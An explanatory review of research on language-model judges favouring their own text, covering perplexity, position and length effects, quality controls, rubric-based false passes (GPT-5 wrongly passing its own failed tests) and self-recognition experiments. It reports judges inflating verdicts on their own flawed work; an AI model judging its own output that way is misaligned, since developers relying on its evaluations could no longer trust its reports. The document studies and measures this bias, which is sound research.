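# Language models' preference for their own text, compared with human egocentric and ownership biases

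## How language models judge text and what it means to favour one's own

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers also use these models as judges, asking them to score one or more texts or pick the better of two. Often the judge wrote one of the texts itself, and many judges then rate their own text above text by other models or by people, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Some of this preference is deserved, since a strong model may well have written the better answer. It is undeserved when the model's text is worse by an independent standard, such as an answer key or a panel of human readers, and the judge still favours it. The effect resembles human vanity, and researchers named it accordingly, but whether the two are alike in more than appearance depends on what causes the effect.

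Language-model judges spread because they are fast and cheap. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to assess the relevance of results in its search engine, Bing. Such judges can also be quite good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Models are also no longer used as judges only at the end of development. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) lists several methods in which a model assesses its own output to revise it, or in which its verdicts help to train a model. When verdicts are used in training, the judge's bias can pass into the trained model.

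### One network, two jobs

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and returns a probability for each possible next word. In its example, the words so far are "so long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. The program can produce an essay by repeating this step. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts.

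Judging is the same operation with a different prompt. The prompt contains a question, a text marked A, a text marked B and an instruction to name the better one, and the verdict is whatever token comes next. Researchers can therefore read off how strongly a model leans as well as which way. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the probability of the token "A" and divide it by the probabilities of "A" and "B" together:

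score of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "A" and 0.2 to "B", with the rest spread over other tokens, text A gets a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The judge can follow this procedure without remembering that it wrote the text. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, prompting does not change a model's weights. It changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it reads. If a model writes a summary on Monday and a researcher pastes it into a new session on Tuesday, the judge has no record of writing it unless the researcher also pastes in Monday's exchange. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) made this a criterion of their tests under the name "memorylessness", which requires each judgment to be made without relying on earlier behaviour.

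A model that writes a summary on Monday and judges it on Tuesday doesn't remember writing it, but it has exactly the same weights, and so all the habits of wording that shaped the summary. A person who rereads old work may also have forgotten writing it, but she has changed in the meantime.

### Perplexity

Those shared dispositions have a measurable trace. Given any text, a model can compute how probable each token was in light of the tokens before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number for how surprising the text is to that model. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

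perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

The product in the brackets is the probability of the whole text. By the chain rule, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, it equals the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This product shrinks with every added token, so the formula takes the Nth root to make texts of different lengths comparable. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, from university lecture notes, gives an equivalent form with logarithms, which is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ p per word.

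Lower perplexity means a text is more predictable to the model. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. If it gives each token a probability of 0.1, the product is 1/10,000 and the perplexity is 10, which can be read as the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words at each step.

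Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same letter can have low perplexity for one model and high perplexity for another. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it was built from tokens the model rated as probable. In the textbook's example, a model continues with "all" in 44 cases out of 100 and with "that" in only 8. A person might write "that" every time, and each use would raise the text's perplexity for the model. The effect should be strongest at temperature zero, a setting where the program always takes the most probable token, which Panickssery and colleagues used to produce their summaries. Wataoka and colleagues' measurements confirmed that models tend to give lower perplexity to their own outputs.

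A model tends to find its own text more predictable than other text, but this is not always so. Stock phrases are predictable whoever writes them, and models that share a developer or much of their training data presumably find one another's prose fairly predictable too. The judge also reads the text inside a different prompt from the one that produced it, so the probabilities it assigns to the words may differ from those it assigned when writing them.

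### Scores, pairs and the order of the texts

Researchers have judges evaluate texts in two main ways. In single-text scoring, the judge sees one text and gives it a score. Zheng and colleagues used a ten-point scale. Panickssery and colleagues used a scale of one to five and averaged the scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so a judge that assigns 0.7 to "4" and 0.3 to "5" gives 4.3. In pairwise choice, the judge sees two texts and picks one. Comparing pairs shows small differences that scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of writers. With 15 models and 50 questions, each judge in Koo and colleagues' study had to compare 5,250 pairs.

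Pairwise choice has its own problem, because many judges' verdicts depend on the order in which the texts appear. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer each question twice, then showed the two very similar answers to three judges in both orders. Claude-v1, an early model from the developer Anthropic, gave the same verdict both times in 23.8% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 75%. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in 65%. This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. But Panickssery and colleagues found the same problem with summaries from different sources. Reversing the order reversed the choice in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2, an open model from the company Meta. None of these models is current, though *MM-JudgeBias (2026)* still finds order sensitivity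 in judges that handle images as well as text.

If a researcher always put the judge's own text first, a preference for whichever text comes first would look like self-preference. So researchers run every pair twice, with the positions swapped. Suppose a judge's preference for its own text is 0.8 when that text comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average, 0.6, is its preference with the effect of position cancelled out. Zheng and colleagues preferred a stricter rule, under which a text wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and any other result counts as a tie.

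Swapping the order of the texts has drawbacks. A judge like Llama 2 changes its verdict nine times in ten when the order is swapped, so few consistent verdicts are left to inform the averages. *Judging the Judges (2026)* reports that swapping significantly lowered the accuracy of three models on adversarial comparisons, by 11.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

Swapping the order of the answers corrects for position bias but not for other preferences, such as one for longer text. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. *Judging the Judges* tested five models and found that three preferred longer text, Claude slightly preferred shorter text, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A model that writes long answers and prefers long answers will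 favour its own text in either order because of its length, not because the model wrote it.

### How the bias got its human names

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe the possibility that language-model judges favour answers they generated themselves. In their tests, which used models that have since been replaced, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data, and the differences were too small, to determine whether the bias existed, but the term became widely used.

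A few months later, Koo and colleagues used the term "egocentric bias", citing a 1979 psychological study by Ross and Sicoly. They defined it as a tendency to prioritise one's own responses regardless of quality, and warned that a better model would naturally choose its own responses more often. They also borrowed the term "compassion fade", which in people is a loss of empathy as the number of identifiable victims grows. They redefined it as a change in a judge's verdict when the prompt shows real model names instead of aliases such as "System Star", a definition that does not involve empathy. These terms describe patterns in the models' output, and using them for both people and models is not evidence that the underlying mechanisms are the same.

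The boldest name came from Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, a title that goes on to speak of "ego". They studied automatic measures of summary quality built on older models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2. They had a range of models summarise 500 news articles from each of two collections, and scored the results with 20 such measures. The scores tended to be highest where the same model had written the summary and supplied the measure. But these measures never ask a model for an opinion. The score is a sum of log-probabilities:

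score = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_m log p_m

Here m is the number of tokens in the summary, p₁ to p_m are their probabilities under the model, and the weights w are normally equal. If each weight is 1/m, the score is minus the logarithm of the perplexity. A high score means that the summary is predictable to the model, as the model's own summaries are for the reason already given. The inflated scores were a real problem for anyone who relied on the measures, but the apparent "ego" came from how the scores were calculated.

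Dietz and colleagues list "LLM Narcissism" among the recurring faults of automatic evaluation, and explain it by saying that judges in effect equate quality with the likelihood of each token. That fairly describes what Liu and colleagues measured, but it is a hypothesis for a judge that answers a prompt with "A" or "B", because nothing in the procedure forces such a judge to prefer probable text. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) question the label in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and trace much of the measured effect to judges' errors on hard questions.

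### What is one's own, and because it is one's own

A retired teacher might find an unsigned essay in a drawer and call it the best thing she has seen on its subject, having forgotten that she wrote it thirty years ago. She prefers her own text, but it would be strange to call her vain. The essay makes the points she finds important, in the kind of sentences she likes, because the same person developed the taste and wrote the prose.

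A writer might recognise a turn of phrase halfway down a page as her own and then think better of the text. The text has not changed, but her preference now depends on her taking it to be hers. This can happen even when she is mistaken. If a friend wrongly tells her that a colleague's essay is one of her own, and she likes it more as a result, she favours it because she takes it to be hers.

Words like "ego" and "narcissism" describe a person who cares that something is hers, so they fit only the recognition and the friend's mistake. The usual experiment with language models does not distinguish these cases from the forgotten essay. Researchers show a judge two unlabelled texts, a procedure known as blind evaluation, and count how often it picks its own. We would expect a surplus of such picks both from the teacher who has forgotten and from the teacher who has recognised her phrase. To separate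 the cases, researchers have to keep the text the same and change what they tell the judge about its author, change how well the judge can identify its own writing, or find text by others that is just as predictable to the judge.

Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in what they call a prosaic sense. A text is a model's own if that model generated it, and they do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. On this definition, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. They test the stronger hypothesis that models prefer their texts because they recognise them. By "recognise" they mean only that the model can pick out its own text when asked, which it might do merely because that text is more predictable. For a model, then, "taking a text to be its own" is best read to mean only that the model classifies the text as its own, based on the text or the prompt, and that this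 classification affects its verdict.

Self-preference has three candidate causes. The first is recognition, in which the judge identifies a text as its own from the text alone and rates it higher for that reason. The second is familiarity, in which the judge rates predictable text higher whoever wrote it, and its own text benefits because it is usually predictable to the judge. The third is attributed authorship, in which the judge rates a text higher because the prompt labels it, truly or falsely, as the judge's own.

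## How much models favour their own text once quality is accounted for

How often a model prefers its own answers is not evidence of bias unless researchers have separately established which answers were better. Suppose a model compares its own answers to 100 questions with a weaker model's and picks its own 90 times. It may have made no mistakes if its answers were better on 90 questions, but if they were better on only 60, it gave itself at least 30 undeserved wins. To account for quality, researchers have used human votes, answer keys, panels of outside models and comparisons with other models' mistakes, and the bias they find depends a great deal on which of these they use.

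### Human votes

Wataoka and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and say which answer is better. Their collection holds 33,000 such comparisons. Eight models that had written some of the answers judged the pairs again, and the researchers scored each judge by how often it agreed with the voters:

bias = P(judge picks its own text, when people preferred that text) − P(judge picks the other text, when people preferred the other)

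A judge scores 0 if it agrees with people equally often whether they favoured its own answer or the rival's. It scores 1 if it always picks its own answer, and below 0 if it tends to underrate its answers.

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of those, a rate of 0.945. They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, a rate of 0.425. The difference between the two rates, 0.520, was the highest score among the eight models. Two open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, also showed a clear bias. The other five models scored closer to zero, and three of them had negative scores.

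Such a number can reflect a disagreement about style, as one of the pairs shows. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave a list straight away. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues regard both answers as good, so it is hard to call either preference wrong.

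Even an impartial judge can get a positive bias score, a problem that matters most for strong models. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs counted above. When one side's answers are usually better, a fair share of its recorded losses will be voter mistakes, and a good judge should disagree with those votes. Suppose a model's answer is truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and the voter and an impartial judge each get 80% of pairs right, independently. The voter will prefer the model's answer in 740 pairs, and the judge will agree in 580 of them, or 78%. The voter will prefer the rival's answer in the other 260, and the judge will agree in 100, or 38%. The impartial judge therefore gets a bias score of 0.40. Some of GPT-4's 0.520 presumably arises in this way, though we can't tell how much from the votes alone.

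### Questions with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided disputes about taste by choosing tasks with right or wrong answers. They used the 500 maths problems in MATH500, multiple-choice factual questions from MMLU, and programming tasks from MBPP+, where running the code shows whether it works. Their eleven judges came from three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and ranged in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals. This matters because a judge with weaker rivals should choose its own answers more often.

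Models that did better on a task also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. But the better models were also more accurate judges, so much of this preference was justified. To measure how much, Chen and colleagues took the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated how often a judge's own answer was the correct one when the judge chose it. For the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, this was 97% of the time on the maths problems. On the other two tasks, it was between 81% and 89% for both Qwen2.5-72B and the best Llama model.

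When Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs in which its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on the maths problems and 73% on MMLU, compared with 55% and 52% across all pairs. On both tasks, models that performed better were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the rival's was right.

A judge's votes for itself can be 97% deserved even though it backs 86% of its own errors, because the first percentage is a share of its votes for itself and the second is a share of its errors. For example, a strong model might judge 100 pairs in which its own answer is right 95 times and wrong 5 times. If it votes for itself in 93 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, then 93 of its 97 votes for itself (96%) are deserved, but it has also backed 80% of its errors. This judge could be acceptable for ranking models, but it would be nearly useless for catching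 its own errors.

The second percentage is also based on few cases when the model is strong. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 maths examples that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong. They measured its support for its own wrong answers at 54%, well below 86%, perhaps partly because they averaged the model's vote probabilities instead of counting its votes.

### Panels of outside models

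Most of the texts that developers give to judges have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of outside models instead. According to Roytburg and colleagues, three models that are neither judges nor contestants (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) compare each pair of texts, and a text counts as better if at least two of them prefer it.

Roytburg and colleagues reran this design on the answers and votes that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released. The tasks were general requests, questions that invite common falsehoods, and German-to-English translation. Where the panel preferred the other text, Llama 3.1 8B still gave its own text an average probability of 39% on the general requests, 38% on the questions and 42% on the translations. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 44%, 29% and 23%.

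A panel of language models costs far less than human readers, but any preference that language models share will be mistaken for quality. If all three members prefer long answers, a long answer will usually count as the better one. The members' agreement beyond chance was also only moderate, between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Even if the panel were always right, 39% would be hard to interpret, because a judge can show a high rate of undeserved self-preference merely by being bad at judging. A judge that could not tell the two texts apart would give its own text 50% on average, and so would one that always picked whichever text came first, once the researchers had averaged over both orders. The smallest judge in the rerun, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave its own inferior answers 49.8%, and given its size it may well have been guessing.

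### Another model's equally wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues set out the problem with a little algebra. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own text really is the better one. Let LSP (for legitimate self-preference) be the average probability with which the judge votes for its own text in those pairs, and let ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) be the same average over the pairs in which its own text is worse. The judge's overall support for itself, SP, is then a weighted average of the two:

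SP = Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP

If the judge voted exactly as the facts warranted, SP would equal Acc. Its bias is the difference, and subtracting Acc from both sides gives

Bias = SP − Acc = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The part before the minus sign measures undeserved credit the judge gave its own text, and the part after it measures deserved credit the judge withheld.

A judge whose text is better in 60% of pairs might support its own text with probability 0.8 when that text is better (its LSP) and 0.45 when it is worse (its ILSP). Its bias is the unearned credit, 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, minus the unrecognised merit, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which gives 0.06. If its LSP were 0.7 instead, the bias would be zero, though the judge would support its worse answers as often as before. A judge that tosses a coin has no preference, and its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, but the formula gives it a bias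 of 0.20 if its text is better in only 30% of pairs.

A small net bias can hide many undeserved votes, and a large one can come from guesswork. Roytburg and colleagues focus on ILSP, where the undeserved votes appear, and add a control. For each question on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, they find other models whose answers also lost to the reference. They replace the judge's answer with one of these and have the judge vote again. The question is just as hard and the substitute is also worse than the reference, but the judge did not write it. If the judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.50 and another model's wrong answer 0.45, only the 0.05 difference can be self-preference. When there are several substitutes, the researchers average over them.

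They applied this control to 37,448 comparisons across four earlier experimental designs, including those of both Chen teams and of Panickssery and colleagues' work on news summaries. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference originally measured remained. In 44% of the experiments, the judges' excess preference for their own text was zero or negative, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

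The average covers a very wide spread, partly because a judge that supports other models' failures more than its own counts as a reduction of over 100%. A few of the results show the range:

| Judge | Task | Support for its own failures | Excess over other models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries (CNN) | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
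| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

The summaries supplied much of the early evidence that models favour their own text. On both collections, CNN and XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave less support to their own inferior summaries than to inferior summaries by other models. These results show no excess support by either model for its own text, but they aren't good evidence that the models are biased against it. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. Each substitute had to be worse than the reference summary but could still be better than GPT-4's, and GPT-4 would then be right to give it more support.

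On MMLU, by contrast, the excess rose steadily with the size of the Qwen judges, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 at 72 billion. On the maths problems, seven of the eleven judges had a negative excess, although the two largest Qwen models again had clearly positive ones.

However, a model's excess preference for its own answers on a multiple-choice test may have nothing to do with authorship. Suppose a model picks C when the correct answer is B, and writes an argument for C. As a judge it still picks C, so it favours that argument, as it would anyone else's argument for C. If the answer substituted for its own argues for D, the model will rate it lower, and the difference will look like self-preference.

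Roytburg and colleagues checked this by allowing only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the maths, coding and multiple-choice tasks, the excess was then slightly or clearly below zero for eight of the eleven judges. The other three still showed an excess of about 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. These three seem to favour their own text for some reason beyond agreeing with its answer, which could be its wording, its reasoning or the fact that they wrote it.

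### False passes

Developers increasingly have judges work through a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a text either meets or fails. A judge with a checklist doesn't have to choose between its own text and a rival's, and one might hope that this would remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve judges to find out. They counted false passes, cases where a text fails a criterion and the judge marks it as met:

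false-pass rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all failed criteria

The judge's false-pass rate on its own texts was divided by its average rate on texts from other model families. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient to both, and a ratio of 2 means that it passes its own failing texts twice as often as those from other families. Being lenient to all texts alike does not raise the ratio.

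The most striking result came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems in which each criterion is a test that the program must pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But it wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed. That error rate of 38% is about 20 times its average of 1.9% for models outside its family.

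A ratio can be large just because its denominator is small, so the difference in percentage points matters too. Llama 4 Scout wrongly passed 79% of its own failures and 68% of other families', a ratio of only 1.17 but a gap of 11 points. GPT-5's ratio was 20 to 1 and its gap was 36 points. Both are large, but the ratio exaggerates how much GPT-5 differs from the other judges.

GPT-5's failures may also be unusually hard to spot. Its programs passed 94% of the tests, and a strong model's mistakes are likely to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues measured how hard a program was to assess by the average accuracy of all twelve judges on it. Of GPT-5's failed tests, 65% were in the harder cases, where average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% for the small model Gemma 3 4B. Among programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was about 14 or 15 in the two harder groups and 7 in an easier one.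 In the easiest group where it had failures to assess, it did not wrongly pass any of them.

They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly able model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B (an open model also from OpenAI), and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Each ratio is based on 209 to 247 tests, and the uncertainty is considerable. For example, the 95% interval against Claude is 3.1 to 12.8.

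A program that fails a test may crash at once or give a nearly correct result, so some failures are harder to spot than others. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges from different families, the committee wrongly passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of models outside its family. GPT-5 had one of the five votes and could sometimes decide the result, but a majority needs at least two other judges to make the same mistake. Some of GPT-5's errors therefore seem to be hard for judges from other families to spot too.

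GPT-5 may also misread a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges that program, so a wrong program would look correct. The same difficulty arises with MMLU, but it is harder to control for here because wrong programs don't come with an answer letter that researchers can match.

The ratios on the other two benchmarks were much smaller. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it came from only 7 false passes among 32 failures, and the interval includes 1. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has criteria that no program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models as their standard. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of other families', a ratio of 1.54. After an adjustment for each judge's general leniency, this bias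 added more than 4 points out of 100 to GPT-5's score. Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 extra points, and leading models' scores often differ by less than that.

### Preference for relatives

A judge may also favour text by other models from its own developer, and this family preference appears in Pombal and colleagues' results. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 overlooked GPT-oss-120B's failures about 12 times as often as those of models outside the family. Compared with failures by outside models, GPT-oss-120B overlooked its own 6 times as often and GPT-5's 9 times as often. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient to GPT-5 than to itself, so it can hardly have favoured texts only because it wrote them, though here again GPT-5's errors may have been harder to find.

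*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) kept the writer's ability out of the comparison. One judge from each of four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared pairs of answers from all four families to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, so any favouritism had to be towards other models in the judge's family.

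The difference between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers can reflect answer quality as well as bias. Across the four families, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 of the available support and the others 0.460 on average, an apparent bias of 0.160, but Qwen also wrote the strongest answers. The Yi judge appeared to have no bias, giving Yi answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, but Yi wrote the weakest answers.

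Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 on average and the Qwen judge gave them 0.620, an excess of 0.076. For Yi's answers the figures were 0.421 and 0.497, the same excess, so the two judges were equally biased. The first method had counted the quality of Qwen's answers as bias in its judge, and had hidden the Yi judge's bias because Yi's answers were weak. Across all four families the excess averaged 0.067, ranging from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma.

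The researchers checked the result against human readers, two of whom agreed on the verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. Taking those verdicts into account did not reduce the effect, but small differences in quality could still explain part of it because the readers' agreement was only moderate. The true preference might also be larger than the measured 0.067. In 55.4% of pairs, the judges changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. The researchers had to treat those pairs as ties, which discards any preference they contained.

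### Judges that mark themselves down

Wataoka and colleagues found negative scores in weak early models, and later work suggests the pattern isn't limited to that period. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of other families', a ratio of 0.71, and Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 0.80. Maverick's ratio was still 0.71 when Pombal and colleagues compared it only with models of similar quality, which suggests it wasn't low simply because the Llama models wrote some of the weakest answers, with mistakes that were easy to see.

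The same two judges were too lenient towards their own programs on LiveCodeBench, where their ratios were 1.34 and 1.17. The direction of a model's bias is evidently not fixed, since a judge may be harsh on its own medical advice but lenient on its own code.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a judge as biased if it systematically favours or disfavours its own text. To control for quality, they use pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their averages differed by no more than 0.25 points. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and received 9.25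 and 9.375.

If the answers are equally good, an impartial judge should pick its own no more often than general habits of choice would predict. Yang and colleagues estimated a baseline for those habits from comparisons that excluded the judge's own answers, and defined the bias as the difference from that baseline. They also required each judge to identify the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a wide gap in quality, because a judge that guessed would otherwise appear unbiased.

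They found that the more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. They call judges that are both discerning and biased "Machiavellian", a term for human character that here describes a pattern in the verdicts.

The method's main weakness is the precision of its scores. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the margin within which two answers count as equal. Many pairs classed as equal may therefore differ in quality. On deliberately difficult cases, the method's classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched that of human experts 79.8% of the time. This is respectable, but some deserved preference could still be counted as bias.

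### Why the measurements disagree

The findings of these studies range from self-preference that nearly vanishes under proper control to a leading model that overlooks its own mistakes twenty times as often as other models' mistakes. Both findings can be correct because they describe different judges on different tasks.

The task matters even when the judges and the control stay the same. Of the eleven judges Roytburg and colleagues tested, seven had a negative excess on the maths problems but only two had one on MMLU. The researchers suggest that judges respond to persuasive styles acquired late in training, which could sway them more on a question of fact than on a calculation. That is a guess, and the shared belief in a wrong answer is at least as plausible an explanation. The format of the judgment probably matters too. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference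 when judges chose between two texts than when they worked through a checklist, although the checklist did not remove it.

In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun, larger Qwen judges favoured their own text more on general requests once quality was accounted for, although a simple measure showed the opposite. Support for their own inferior answers fell from 49.8% for the smallest model to 22.3% for the one with 32 billion parameters, but the excess over their support for other models' inferior answers rose from −0.2 to 11.9 points. Small judges make many mistakes that have little to do with who wrote the text, while large judges make fewer mistakes but a larger share of them favour the judge's own text. An average over many small judges, such as the 10.4%, is therefore a poor guide to how a strong judge will behave. GPT-5 was not among the judges, though it helped to establish which summaries were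 better.

Strong models also make errors that are hard to see, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Pombal and colleagues' ratio compares one judge's leniency towards different writers, so it has the same flaw that Awuni and colleagues found in the obvious measure of family preference. When GPT-5 misses more of its own errors than of Gemma's, it may be favouring its own code, or its errors may be harder to spot. Restricting the comparison to tests that both models' code failed removes some of the difference in difficulty, and the ratio falls from 20 to between 5 and 12.

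The studies also disagree about whether a judge does better if it reasons at length before its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the preference for wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the excess fell from 23 points to 10 for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but rose from −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B on the maths problems. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned on IFEval and saw no reduction. A model that reasons longer may find its mistake, or it may reconstruct the argument that led to it.

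For a judge as strong as GPT-5, the cleanest test would be the one Awuni and colleagues used for model families. Researchers would give the same failed GPT-5 programs to other judges of similar accuracy and count how often those judges wrongly pass them. If the other judges also missed around 38% of the failures, the bias would come from how hard the errors are to detect. If they missed far fewer, GPT-5 would be worse than comparable judges at detecting errors in its own work.

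## Whether models recognise their own text and whether recognition causes the preference

Recognition can cause a model to favour its own text only if the model can recognise that text. Researchers test several abilities under the name of recognition, and a model can have one without the others. The least demanding is telling two authors apart, as a person might sort letters by handwriting without knowing who wrote them. To identify a text as its own, a model also needs some knowledge of what its own writing looks like. Within a single session, a model might also be able to tell which words it produced and which somebody else inserted, even if the style is the same throughout.

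Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a model that could tell texts apart but not identify which were its own. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the study of news summaries.) They tested a base version of Llama 3, trained only to predict text, and a chat version that Meta trained further to answer users' requests. Both wrote longer news summaries than the human ones, and both relied on length when asked which of two summaries was theirs. The chat version correctly chose the longer summary as its own. The base version chose the shorter one, and did worse than when all the texts had the same length.

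### Where the hypothesis comes from

The idea that models acting as judges prefer their own texts because they recognise them comes from Panickssery and colleagues. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, CNN and XSUM, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise them. They then showed each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. In one prompt they asked which summary the model had written, and in a separate prompt they asked which it preferred.

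GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 performed close to chance. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones. When shown one summary at a time, GPT-4 very rarely labelled any as its own, even those it had written, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 labelled too many as their own.

The researchers then fine-tuned the two weaker models by training them further on examples with the right answer supplied. They report that after training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their detailed results support this for GPT-3.5 on the kind of article it had trained on, but the tuned Llama 2's average confidence in the correct answer was only 0.45 to 0.79. As the models' recognition scores rose, their preference for their own summaries increased linearly.

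Training of any kind might have moved both scores, so Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on tasks unrelated to authorship. Their scores fell on the same line, which the researchers took as a sign that the training procedure had not distorted the relationship. The table gives some of GPT-3.5's scores on CNN summaries, each of which is the average probability the model gave to its own summary.

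| Training given to GPT-3.5 | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary (CNN articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick its own summary (XSUM articles) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

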